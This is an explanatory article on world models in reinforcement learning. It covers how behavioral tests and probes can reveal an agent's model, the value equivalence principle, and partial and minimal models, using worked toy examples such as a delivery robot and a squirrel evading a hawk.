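# Value-equivalent and partial world models, and what behavioral tests can reveal about them

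## What is a world model, and how can behavior test for one?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is the part of a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, especially in response to its own actions. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by Fei-Fei Li and the company World Labs, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. A system with a good world model can plan, because it can compare several courses of action without trying each one. Knowing what model an AI system works from can also help people predict what it will do.

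It is often hard to tell whether a system has a world model. Some systems contain a module that their designers built to serve as one. Others are single neural networks trained only to act well or to continue sequences, and they may or may not have formed an internal model of their surroundings. Even a module built as a world model can be accurate about some things and badly wrong about others. An obvious test is to give the system a task and watch what it does. How much this can establish depends on how accurate a model the system needs to behave well, and the model can often be less accurate than one might expect.

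### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards how to act. A delivery robot can illustrate the field's basic terms.

The robot stands in the hall of a building with a parcel for an office upstairs. A *state* is a description of everything about the situation at one moment that matters to the problem. Here the three states are the robot's possible locations, which are the hall, the landing, and the office. An *action* is something the agent can do, and in the hall the robot can take the elevator or the stairs. The elevator works with probability 0.8 and takes the robot to the office; otherwise the robot stays in the hall. The stairs always lead to the landing, and one more step always leads from the landing to the office. These probabilities make up the *transition function*, $P(s' \mid s,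 a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to next state $s'$. The environment is *Markov* if this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step. It is 10 for reaching the office, where the trip ends, and 0 otherwise. A *discount factor*, $\gamma$, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step later is worth nine tenths as much. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the elevator". The *value function* of a policy, $v_\pi(s)$, is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$.

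By the stairs, the robot gets nothing on the first step and 10 on the second, so the value of the hall is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. By the elevator, it gets 10 with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it is back where it started, one step later:

$$v(\text{hall}) = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times v(\text{hall}),$$

which gives about 9.76. The elevator is better, though not by much.

The unknown value stands on both sides of that equation. The *Bellman operator* turns the equation into a procedure. It takes any guess $v$ at the values and returns a new one:

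$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. If the robot's policy is to take the elevator and the first guess is zero everywhere, successive updates put the value of the hall at 8, then 9.44, then 9.70, and so on toward 9.76. The environment enters this formula only through the rewards and through an average over the values of the next states. Two different transition functions can therefore produce the same update, and the theory of value-equivalent models starts from that fact.

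Outside toy examples, an agent rarely has access to the full state. It receives *observations*, such as camera images, which may look the same on every floor of the building.

### Agents with and without a model

A model-based agent uses a transition function and rewards, either learned or supplied, to decide what to do, for instance by running Bellman updates or simulating possible futures. A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience. After enough trips, a model-free delivery robot might have two values for the hall, 9.76 for the elevator and 9 for the stairs. It would pick the option with the higher value, but the two values don't encode where the stairs lead.

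The label "model-free" describes how engineers built and trained an agent, and what the agent learned is a separate question. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points to mounting evidence that model-free agents may learn implicit world models. The paper also recalls the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior needs no explicit representation of it, a view that the existence of model-free agents that handle many tasks seems to support.

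### Three things people call a world model

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Three uses of the term matter for testing.

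In reinforcement learning, a world model is usually a one-step predictor: from a state and an action, it gives a probability for each possible next state. Richens and colleagues define it as any approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition function with a bounded error,

$$|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le \epsilon.$$

If the delivery robot's model puts the elevator's chance of working at 0.7, it is off by 0.1. Predicting one step ahead is enough, because in a Markov environment one can feed each predicted state back into the model to forecast the results of any policy. The states must be those of the environment, because a network that can define its own internal states can make prediction trivial. Zhu gives the example of an encoder that maps every history to the same constant, which makes the next internal state perfectly predictable but is useless for making decisions.

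Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often use "world model" to mean instead a representation of the *current* state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this meaning in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, and do not require the network to be able to simulate the results of actions. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network takes in camera images. Some of the network's activations (the numbers its units compute between input and output) represent the robot's position on a floor plan of the room. A real example is a network for the board game Othello, where a fairly simple function recovers the state of the board from the activations.

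In the third use, which has spread with video generation, a world model is a simulator that produces observations, the images that someone moving through a scene would see. Google's *Project Genie*, the announcement of a tool for creating interactive worlds, describes a world model as simulating an environment's dynamics, including the effects of actions. The tool's underlying system, Genie 3, generates the path ahead as the user moves. World Labs calls Genie 3 a "renderer" and reserves "simulator" for models that output the state itself, with its geometry and physics. It objects that a renderer's buildings can look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through the city.

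From here on, "world model" means the one-step predictor, to a stated accuracy, unless a section says otherwise.

The choice of definition changes what a test has to show. If a world model is a one-step predictor, the evidence must concern the consequences of actions, including actions the agent would never take. If it is a representation of the current state, the evidence must concern what the activations contain, which even a perfect score does not establish. Li and colleagues point out that one could easily write a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The table would still count as a world model under the one-step definition, because its predictions are exact.

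The image quality of a video generator can be misleading evidence of how well it models the world. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a generator may produce very realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it fails to preserve hidden parts of the state or gets the effects of interventions wrong. A compact model can also produce poor images while holding everything that control requires.

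### Testing by behavior

A behavioral test uses only an agent's choices, outputs or scores, not its internal workings, so the same test can work for a neural network, a hand-written program or a person.

The simplest example is a task score, such as the delivery robot's average discounted reward over many trips. A robot that plans with a perfect model will take the elevator and average 9.76, the best possible result, but so will a robot that contains only the stored rule "in the hall, take the elevator". *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen et al., 2025) raises this objection to the usual reinforcement learning benchmarks, where high scores may come from memorized policies.

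A choice between two goals can reveal more. Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that can succeed either by repairing a faulty machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. Every step of the repair has to go right, and the engineer may be hard to find. If the robot is good at picking the route more likely to succeed, one choice shows only that the chosen route is at least about as likely to succeed as the other. A tester can narrow down the probabilities by varying the options.

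A tester can also change the reward and observe how the agent behaves before it has had time to relearn. Suppose the recipient now waits on the landing, so that reaching the landing earns a reward of 10 and reaching the office earns nothing. Once a model-based robot has the new reward, it can use its model to work out that the stairs lead to the landing. A model-free robot still has its old value estimates, so it keeps taking the elevator until experience corrects them.

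Psychologists run tests of this kind on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with the rewards swapped. Finally, they chose between the two starting stimuli. To change their preference, participants had to connect each starting stimulus with its new reward, and researchers have traditionally treated this change as a sign of model-based learning.

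Warrier and colleagues built a protocol, WorldTest, around such changes. An agent first explores an environment without reward for as long as it chooses. It then gets an explicit objective in an altered version of that environment. In AutumnBench, a set of small grid worlds that follows the protocol, the agent may have to fill in hidden parts of a final frame, report when the rules of the environment have changed, or plan how to reach a target arrangement. The agent gets a description of the type of task in advance, but not the particulars, and its score depends only on its behavior.

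### Looking inside instead

The alternative is to read the network's activations. Researchers usually train a small predictor, called a *probe*, to recover some feature of the world from them, such as which floor the delivery robot is on. They may then alter the activations and check whether the agent acts as though the world had changed.

Probes can find information that behavior doesn't reveal. Richens and colleagues, whose own method works from an agent's choices, concede that an agent could learn a world model and still perform badly because of errors in planning. Their method might then miss the model where a probe would find it. But probing requires access to the network's activations, which a developer may keep private. The probe is also itself trained, so it may supply part of the information it seems to find in the network. Li and colleagues propose formal criteria to exclude trivial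 successes. Recovering the current state with a probe also does not show that the network can predict the next one.

### What a pass or a failure leaves open

The main difficulty for behavioral tests is that an agent may need to be right only about what affects its choices. Suppose the delivery robot has a model and always takes the route that the model rates higher. It will take the elevator whenever the model puts the elevator's chance of working above about 0.47, the point at which the two routes are equally good. The true chance is 0.8. Models that put it at 0.5 or 1.0 are both wrong, but they lead to the same action and the same score. The model could even wrongly show the stairs ending at a locked door. Since the robot never takes the stairs, this mistake doesn't affect its score until it has to deliver to someone on the landing.

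A different task can expose some of these errors. Suppose the robot loses half a point each time it tries the elevator. The elevator is still the better route, scoring 9.15 to the stairs' 9, but now a robot will choose it only if its model puts the elevator's chance of success above about 0.74. The robot with 0.5 takes the stairs, so the tester can see that something is wrong. The robots with 0.75 and 1.0 both still take the elevator. The result therefore depends on the *task family*, the set of goals or rewards from which the tester draws the tasks. A fact about the environment is *decision-relevant* for a family if it changes which action is best in at least one of its tasks.

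Engineers have good reasons to build agents that model only part of their environment. Zhu stresses that a world model need not capture everything about an environment, and calls a learned representation "control-sufficient" if an agent using it can do as well as one using the full history. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, plans with a model trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, but not to reproduce the board or the screen.

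An agent that passes may have an accurate world model, a model that is wrong in ways the tasks did not test, or no model and a stored rule that happened to fit. An agent that fails may have no model, a model that is mostly right but wrong on one point that matters to the decision, or an accurate model and a planner too weak to use it. It may also gather or use evidence poorly. Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models on AutumnBench, and attribute the AI models' much lower scores to differences in how people and the models explore and update their beliefs. Harder tasks reduce the risk of crediting an agent with a model it lacks, but they also require more planning, which raises the risk of missing a model in an agent that plans badly.

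## When do two different models give the same values?

Suppose a robot in another building uses a faulty elevator. From the ground floor, the elevator stops at floor 1 or floor 2, with probability 0.5 each, and never reaches floor 3. The robot gets 0 points for arriving at floor 1, 10 points for floor 2 and 5 points for floor 3. A ride is therefore worth $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5$ points on average.

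Suppose the robot plans with a model in which the elevator always goes to floor 3, the one floor where it never actually stops. The model predicts the wrong floor on every ride, but it correctly values a ride at 5 points. A planner that uses the model only to calculate a ride's value will therefore compare the elevator correctly with any alternative, such as a staircase that leads to 4 points or one that leads to 6.

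Many other wrong models do equally well. Let a model give the three floors probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. To predict 5 points it must satisfy

$$10\,p_2 + 5\,p_3 = 5, \qquad p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1.$$

The first equation gives $p_3 = 1 - 2p_2$, and the second then gives $p_1 = p_2$. So the models that give the correct value for this payoff are exactly those of the form $(t,\ t,\ 1-2t)$, with $t$ anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The truth is $t = 0.5$, "always floor 3" is $t = 0$, and $t = 1/3$ makes all three floors equally likely.

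A second payoff can separate them. If floor 1 now pays 10 points and the other floors pay nothing, a ride is really worth 5 points, while a model from the family predicts $10t$. Only $t = 0.5$ gives the right answer, so the two payoffs together leave nothing but the truth. The choice of the second payoff matters, though. Swapping the original rewards of floors 1 and 2, to make the payoffs 10, 0 and 5, may look like a demanding new task, but every model in the family predicts $10t + 5(1-2t) = 5$ points, which is correct. (All this assumes that one can see the predicted values. The robot's choices alone would reveal less.)

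### The value equivalence principle

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a general theory. They define a model as a pair, a reward function and a transition function. Any such pair yields a Bellman operator for every policy, by the formula in the previous section. Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a number to each state. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ if

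$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V},$$

where $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ is the operator of one model and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ that of the other. The two updates must agree in every state. The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ can be the value functions of actual policies, but they don't have to be. In the elevator example, the policy is "take the elevator", and each list of payoffs serves as a function $v$ on the floors. The discount factor multiplies both sides alike, so it makes no difference. (A later variant, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), asks only that a model give each policy its true value function.)

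The sets $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ describe what the model is for. If a planner only applies policies in $\Pi$ to functions in $\mathcal{V}$, it can use either of two equivalent models with the same result, so an engineer can pick whichever is easier to learn or store.

Adding a policy to $\Pi$ or a function to $\mathcal{V}$ adds conditions, so the class of models equivalent to the true model either shrinks or stays the same. The true model meets every condition, so it belongs to the class whenever the designer's candidate models include it. When $\Pi$ contains all possible policies and $\mathcal{V}$ contains all possible functions, only the true model meets every condition, so if it isn't among the candidates, the class is empty and the designer has to decide which errors to accept.

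The idea that a model should suit its use predates 2020. In *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) called it "an overkill" to fit a model by the probability it assigns to the data, because this ignores the decision problem. Their alternative, *value-aware model learning*, penalizes a model for its error in the expected value of the next state. Because the planner's value function is not known in advance, the penalty uses the largest error over a set of candidate value functions.

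Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, sets out how the two kinds of error relate. For one state and action, write $P$ for the true distribution over next states and $\hat P$ for the model's. Then

$$\Big|\sum_{s'} \big(P(s') - \hat P(s')\big)\, v(s')\Big| \;\le\; \|P - \hat P\|_1 \max_{s'} |v(s')| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P)}\; \max_{s'} |v(s')|.$$

The left side is the error in the expected value. The middle term contains $\|P - \hat P\|_1$, which adds up the errors in all the probabilities. The right side contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, which the usual training method is designed to minimize. A small divergence is therefore sufficient for accurate values, but not necessary. The model "always floor 3" is an extreme case. Its error in expected value is 0, but the middle term is $2 \times 10 = 20$ points, and the divergence is infinite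 because the model gives zero probability to both floors where the elevator really stops. Farahmand gives an even simpler case, in which the planner's value functions are all constant, so every model has zero error, however bad its probabilities.

The worst-case penalty can be hard to minimize, so the 2018 paper replaces it with an iterative method. To carry out one Bellman update without error, the planner needs only a model that correctly predicts the expected value of the current value function. The method therefore refits the model at each round to the current value function. Grimm and colleagues added a description of the whole class of models that pass such tests, and of how fast that class shrinks.

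### How many policies and functions pin down the truth?

Assume from here on that the model's rewards are correct and only its transitions may be wrong. (Otherwise an error in the rewards could cancel an error in the transitions for one function but not for another.) A model that gives correct updates for some set of functions then also gives correct updates for every weighted sum of them, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The set of all such weighted sums is called the *span* of the functions. Adding a new function narrows the class of models only if it lies outside this span. The swapped payoffs in the elevator example, $(10, 0, 5)$, did not narrow the class because they equal a constant 10 on every floor minus the original $(0, 10, 5)$, and every model predicts a constant payoff correctly.

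Policies can be combined even more freely, because the weights can differ from state to state. If a model gives correct updates for every policy that always takes the same action, it gives correct updates for all policies, since any policy is a state-by-state mixture of these constant ones. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a model that gives correct updates for the four constant policies therefore also does so for all $4^{10}$ (more than a million) deterministic policies.

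Grimm and colleagues use these facts to bound the size of the class. Write $|S|$ for the number of states and $|A|$ for the number of actions. A model needs a probability for each combination of state, action and next state, which makes $|S|^2|A|$ numbers. Each policy paired with each function supplies one linear equation per state. With $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions there are $mk|S|$ equations, and so the dimension of the class, meaning the number of quantities that can still vary freely, is at most

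$$|S|^2|A| - mk|S| = |S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big).$$

"Independent" means that no function is a weighted sum of the others and that, in every state, no policy's action probabilities are a weighted sum of the other policies' probabilities. The constant policies meet this condition, but two policies that differ in only one state do not, because the second adds equations only for that state.

A transition function for 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free parameters, because each of the 40 state-action pairs has 10 probabilities, and the last follows from the other nine. With the four constant policies and three functions, the bound is $10 \times (40 - 12) = 280$. With ten functions it is 0, and only the true transition function remains.

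The bound ignores the constraint that probabilities sum to one, so with no functions it gives 400, more than the 360 parameters that exist. The constraint acts like one extra function, a constant payoff, whose expected value is correct under every model. If no weighted sum of the chosen functions is constant, three functions leave at most 240 free parameters, not 280, and nine functions are enough to fix the model. For the same reason, two payoffs were enough for an elevator with three floors. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning to recover transition probabilities from an agent's learned values. It treats the values for different goals as "test functions" on an unknown distribution and notes that $n-1$ suitable averages determine $n$ probabilities.

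Having too few policies is a more lasting problem than having too few functions. With one policy and ten functions, the bound is still 300. If that policy is "always take the elevator", no payoff can reveal a mistake about the stairs.

The dimension counts the directions in which a model can be wrong but doesn't measure how far wrong it can be. For example, the elevator's class after one payoff has dimension one, but it ranges from the true model to a model that mispredicts every ride. The number of functions needed also grows with the number of states, and even a toy game with 250 states could need 249 functions.

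### Why likelihood training can miss an equivalent model

The usual way to train a transition model is *maximum-likelihood estimation*, which picks the candidate model that assigns the highest probability to the observed transitions. If the candidates include the true model and there is enough data, this method finds it, and the true model is value equivalent for any purpose. Grimm and colleagues prove that when the candidates are too simple to include the true model, the maximum-likelihood model can fail to be value equivalent even though another candidate is.

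The example has three states. The agent earns a point each time it arrives in state 1. From states 2 and 3, every action leads back to state 1. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, and the better action is the one more likely to keep it there. States 2 and 3 are equally good, so a planner doesn't need to distinguish them. Each candidate model, however, has only one adjustable number per action, $\theta$, which is the probability it gives to state 2. It splits the rest evenly between states 1 and 3.

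| | Action $a$: chances of states 1, 2, 3 | Action $b$: chances of states 1, 2, 3 | Action that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $b$ |
| Value-based training | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ |

For action $a$, the likelihood is highest when $\theta$ matches the true frequency of state 2, which is 0.4. The remaining 0.6 is split equally between states 1 and 3, so the predicted chance of staying in state 1 is 0.3, half its true value. An agent that plans with this model picks the wrong action. The value-based model was trained on the single function $(1, 0, 0)$, which depends only on the chance of reaching state 1. It gets that chance as close to 0.6 as the candidates allow and puts the rest of the probability on state 3, where action $a$ never leads. An agent that plans with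 this model acts optimally, even though the model has the worst possible likelihood because it gives probability zero to an outcome that happens 40 percent of the time.

In that case, no candidate is exactly equivalent, because none can reach 0.6. If the true probabilities for action $a$ were 0.5, 0.5 and 0, $(0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5)$ would predict the value of every policy perfectly. But maximum likelihood would still choose $(0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.25)$, and the agent would still prefer $b$.

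One function is enough here because of how planning works in this environment. Any function that gives states 2 and 3 the same number is a multiple of $(1, 0, 0)$ plus a constant. A Bellman update of such a function again gives states 2 and 3 the same number, because both lead to state 1. A planner that starts with a function of this kind will therefore never produce any other kind. Grimm and colleagues prove the general version: if the Bellman updates of all policies keep a planner within some set of functions, then a model that is equivalent for all policies and for a basis of that set leads to the same solution as the true model. (A basis is a collection of independent functions whose span is the whole set.)

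### Experiments with small models

Grimm and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by comparing the two kinds of training in three simple environments. In "four rooms", an agent looks for a rewarding corner in a grid with 68 states, and one move in ten does not go as intended. In "catch", which has 250 states, it slides a paddle under a falling ball. In "cart-pole", it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, and the state is five continuous numbers. They used a random policy to collect a million transitions, trained a model on this data, computed a policy from the model, and then scored that policy in the real environment, over 30 runs.

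They deliberately kept the models too small. In the two grid environments, every predicted move had to pass through an intermediate category, and there were fewer categories than states. In cart-pole, they put a similar restriction on the layers of a neural network. Cart-pole has no randomness for a likelihood model to capture, so they compared value equivalence with a network trained to minimize the squared error of the predicted next state.

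The value-equivalent models need a set of policies and a set of functions. Each policy always took the same action, and there was one policy per action. In some of the tests, on four rooms and catch, the functions were the true value functions of randomly generated policies. Value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison, and their advantage was largest when the model was most restricted. These tests were somewhat generous, because the researchers computed the value functions from the real environment, and an agent that is still learning doesn't have access to them. In other tests, the functions came from the range that the agent's own value estimator could represent. For cart-pole, the researchers used five small neural networks with random weights and replaced them at every training step. Value-equivalent models mostly did better here too, and this result is more convincing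 because it didn't depend on knowing the true value functions.

The advantage did not carry over easily to harder problems. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that replacing likelihood with a value-aware loss in existing algorithms worked well only on easy control tasks, such as cart-pole and swinging up a pendulum. Getting good results on some simulated walking and swimming robots required a modified algorithm. In *λ-AC*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) blame many of the earlier failures on how researchers had built the models. On a simulated walking task, value-aware training did much better when the model used a learned internal representation of the state and had an additional loss for predicting its next internal state. That loss is stricter than value equivalence because it penalizes errors in the predicted state even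 when they don't affect the value. A model that works well in practice may therefore contain more of the world than the value-based part of its training required.

The theory compares expected values, but in a random environment an algorithm often has only one sampled prediction to compare with one sampled outcome. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the common value-aware losses, including MuZero's, then also penalize a model for the spread of the values it predicts. In the elevator example with the original payoffs, the true model predicts 0 or 10 points at random and the real ride also yields 0 or 10 at random, so the average squared gap between them is 50. For "always floor 3" the gap is only 25. This does no harm as long as both models predict the right average. But if floor 3 paid 6 points,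 "always floor 3" would predict the wrong average and still have a lower loss than the true model, 26 against 50. The paper corrects for this by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the spread, and subtracting it. In tests on simulated humanoid robots, the correction clearly improved performance with a MuZero-style loss.

A model can get expected values right without representing chance. "Always floor 3" does so because floor 3 happens to be worth exactly as much as an average ride. Voelcker and colleagues prove that when the states form a continuous, connected space, and the transitions and values vary smoothly enough, some state is always worth exactly the average, so a model with no randomness can predict the expected next value perfectly. Accurate values are therefore poor evidence that a model captures the randomness of its environment. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for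 learning to reach goals from recorded data, lets a predicted state differ from the real next state as long as both lie on the same level set of the value function, meaning that they are equally good places from which to reach the goal.

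## How much of the world can a model leave out and still plan well?

Under the value equivalence principle, a model must reproduce single Bellman updates for every function in a chosen set. This is often more than planning requires. A planner applies many updates in a row and uses only the final values, so errors that cancel along the way do no harm. *Proper Value Equivalence* therefore defines a weaker requirement, and a model that meets it can ignore more of its environment.

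### From one update to the final values

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, A and B, switching rooms at every step. It earns 1 point each time it leaves A and nothing when it leaves B, and the discount factor is 0.9. Now consider a model in which the robot stays where it starts and earns a constant 0.526 points per step in A, or 0.474 in B. After one Bellman update, this model and the environment usually disagree. After two updates they agree, whatever function the planner started from, because two real steps bring the robot back to its starting room, and the model's discounted rewards over two steps add up to what the robot earns on the round trip.

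A model is *order-k value equivalent* if $k$ updates in a row give the right result:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v = \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

When $\mathcal{V}$ contains all functions, only the true model passes at order 1, but others can pass at higher orders, as the motionless model does at order 2. A model that passes at order 2 also passes at orders 4, 6 and so on, so the class at each of these orders is at least as large as the class at order 2.

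The more updates the planner applies, the less its starting function matters, because each update discounts it further. In the limit the starting function drops out, and the updates for each policy converge to that policy's value function. The requirement is then just

$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi,$$

and a model that meets it is *proper value equivalent*. The designer no longer has to choose any functions, only policies. A single update is enough to check the condition: a model gives a policy its true value function exactly when the model's update for that policy leaves the true value function unchanged. (MuZero's training loss is, roughly, a way of seeking such a model for the agent's current policy.)

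The motionless model passes this test because the robot has only one policy. Suppose the robot can also wait, which earns nothing. Going from A to B and then waiting there is worth 1 point, but the model still gives it a value of 5.26.

### Why many models remain, and why any of them will do

Adding policies doesn't always expose a wrong model. In the faulty elevator of the previous section, suppose the trip ends wherever the elevator stops, with the same payoffs as before (0, 10 and 5 points). No policy can change a floor's payoff, so adding policies provides no new payoffs to test the model on. Every model of the form $(t,\ t,\ 1-2t)$ gives every policy its true value, including "always floor 3".

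The best policy in any of these models is also the best in the environment, because a model that gives each policy its true value ranks the policies as the environment does. The paper proves that the model only needs to give the true values of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, because at least one of them is optimal.

This leaves still more room for error. Suppose a robot faces two buttons. The green one earns 10 points and ends the task. The red one does nothing half the time and otherwise locks the robot out for good, but the robot's model predicts that it always locks the robot out. Always pressing green is worth 10 and always pressing red is worth 0, both in the model and in reality. Choosing by coin flip each time is actually worth about 6.7, because the robot sometimes gets a second try, but the model values it at 5. The model is wrong about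 this policy but still leads the robot to the green button.

The guarantee needs all the deterministic policies. If the designer drops one, the model may get that policy's value wrong, and that policy may be the only optimal one. The delivery robot from the first section has two policies in the hall, the elevator (worth 9.76) and the stairs (worth 9). A model that only has to be right about the stairs may give the elevator a 0.4 chance of working. The elevator then looks worth 8.7, and the robot takes the stairs. Dropping a bad policy is risky too, since the model may overestimate its value.

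Checking every policy is infeasible in all but very small environments. The paper's test grid, a version of "four rooms" with 104 cells and four actions, has $4^{104}$ deterministic policies, a number with 63 digits. Practical methods train on a sample of policies, so they lose the guarantee.

In that grid, the researchers trained 120 randomly initialized models for each of several orders of equivalence. At higher orders, the models differed more from one another, and a wider range of them led to optimal plans. One model trained to be proper value equivalent often moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid does not allow. Among models of limited capacity, those trained only on deterministic policies led to better plans than those also trained on stochastic ones.

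### Features that don't matter

A model can be wrong about far more when part of the state is irrelevant to the task. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with 10 positions, past a screen that shows one of 1,000 pictures. The state consists of the position and the picture, so there are 10,000 states. With four actions, there are 40,000 state-action pairs, each with 9,999 free transition probabilities, or about 400 million in all.

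If values depend only on position and the model has the right rewards, getting the probabilities of the 10 next positions right is enough. That fixes nine numbers per pair, or 360,000 in total. The other 399.6 million, or 99.9 percent, can take any values that keep the probabilities valid, so the model may freeze the screen or shuffle the pictures at random. The proof in *Proper Value Equivalence* uses models in which the position changes correctly but the screen always jumps to one particular picture. There is one such model for each picture, so the class here has at least 1,000 members.

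This result requires values to depend only on position for every policy in the set, which rules out policies that react to the pictures. If a robot turns left when it sees a cat and right when it sees a dog, its future depends on which pictures come next, so a model has to predict them to evaluate that policy correctly. Leaving such policies out is harmless if the pictures affect neither the rewards nor the robot's movement, because some policy that ignores the pictures is then optimal, but the designer has to know in advance that this condition holds.

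### Two kinds of partial model

A model that gets the pictures wrong still uses computation to predict them, whereas a *partial model* leaves some predictions out. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that predict only certain parts of the state from models that predict the results of only some state-action pairs. For the corridor robot, the first kind could predict position alone, and the second could predict both position and pictures, but only for the action "move forward".

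A model can be partial both in what it predicts and in when it applies. Talvitie and Singh (2008), in *Simple Local Models for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give the example of a ball that bounces back and forth along a line of pixels. At each step it moves one pixel with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays put. To predict whether the ball will be in one particular pixel next, a model needs information only about that pixel and its neighbors. A model that applies only when the ball is in that pixel needs even less, because the probability is always 0.5. A complete model has to keep track of the ball's position and direction, so it becomes more complex as the line gets longer.

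Some tasks don't require forecasting the future. In *Maintaining Predictions Over Time Without a Model*, Talvitie and Singh discuss Three Card Monte, in which a dealer swaps face-down cards and the player must find one special card. A player who follows each swap can win every time without knowing what the dealer will do next. They do not count the player's knowledge as a model of the game, because it cannot be used to simulate the game's future.

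Khetarpal and colleagues study models that cover only some actions. Their simulated robot arm has to move blocks close together, and a large language model predicts the result of each possible move. In the partial version, the language model first lists the feasible moves, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, and the planner considers only those. With three blocks, the full version found no rewarding state within its budget of four simulations and did not finish the task in ten steps. The partial version needed 2.75 simulations and five steps on average. These results are averages over only four runs, but we should expect a large effect because having fewer actions to choose from can greatly shorten a search. For example, if a task needs one specific sequence of five actions, random search takes $10^5 = 100{,}000$ tries on average with ten actions to choose from, and $3^5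 = 243$ with three.

The saving depends on the list being right. If it omits a necessary action, the search never succeeds. In another test, the researchers gave the planner a perfect simulator but an inaccurate list of feasible moves, and it failed badly. Their remedy is to try the omitted actions occasionally, which keeps most of the speed. (They also prove that one can recover a partial model from the behavior of a sufficiently capable agent.)

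### Modeling only what the task requires

In *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, Alver and Precup (2023) call a partial model, which leaves out some features, value equivalent if every policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. This is weaker than proper value equivalence, because the model may assign the wrong values to suboptimal policies. The model is *minimal* if it contains only the relevant features, those necessary and sufficient for a value-equivalent model to exist.

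The main example is a squirrel that has to cross a row of 16 cells to reach a nut. A hawk flies back and forth overhead at five times the squirrel's speed, and the squirrel can hide in bushes. The world also contains a drifting cloud, wind and changing weather, none of which matter. The minimal model contains the squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction. Planning with it led to optimal behavior. Planning with a model that had both positions, the cloud and the wind but lacked the hawk's direction led to serious losses.

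Leaving out the cloud reduces the computation needed for planning. If the hawk can be in any of 16 cells and fly in two directions, the minimal model has $16 \times 16 \times 2 = 512$ states. If the cloud can also be in any of 16 cells, including it multiplies the number of states by 16. Value iteration is a standard planning method that repeats Bellman updates with the best action in each state. The computation for each round grows with the square of the number of states, so adding the cloud increases it 256-fold.

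A smaller model also needs less data. Alver and Precup adapt a known bound on the *planning loss*, the value an agent loses because it had to estimate its model from limited data. With $n$ observations of each state-action pair, the loss is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{2NM|A|}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $N$ is the number of states in the model, and $M$ is the number of policies that would be optimal under some transition function. Since $M$ can grow exponentially with the number of states, the bound can grow with the square root of that number, and 16 times as many states could make it about four times as large. A separate bound on the total number of samples needed for accurate action values grows in direct proportion to the number of states. These are upper limits, and actual losses may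 be much smaller. In the squirrel's world, with 3 to 20 samples per state-action pair and 50 runs per model, the minimal model did have the lowest planning loss.

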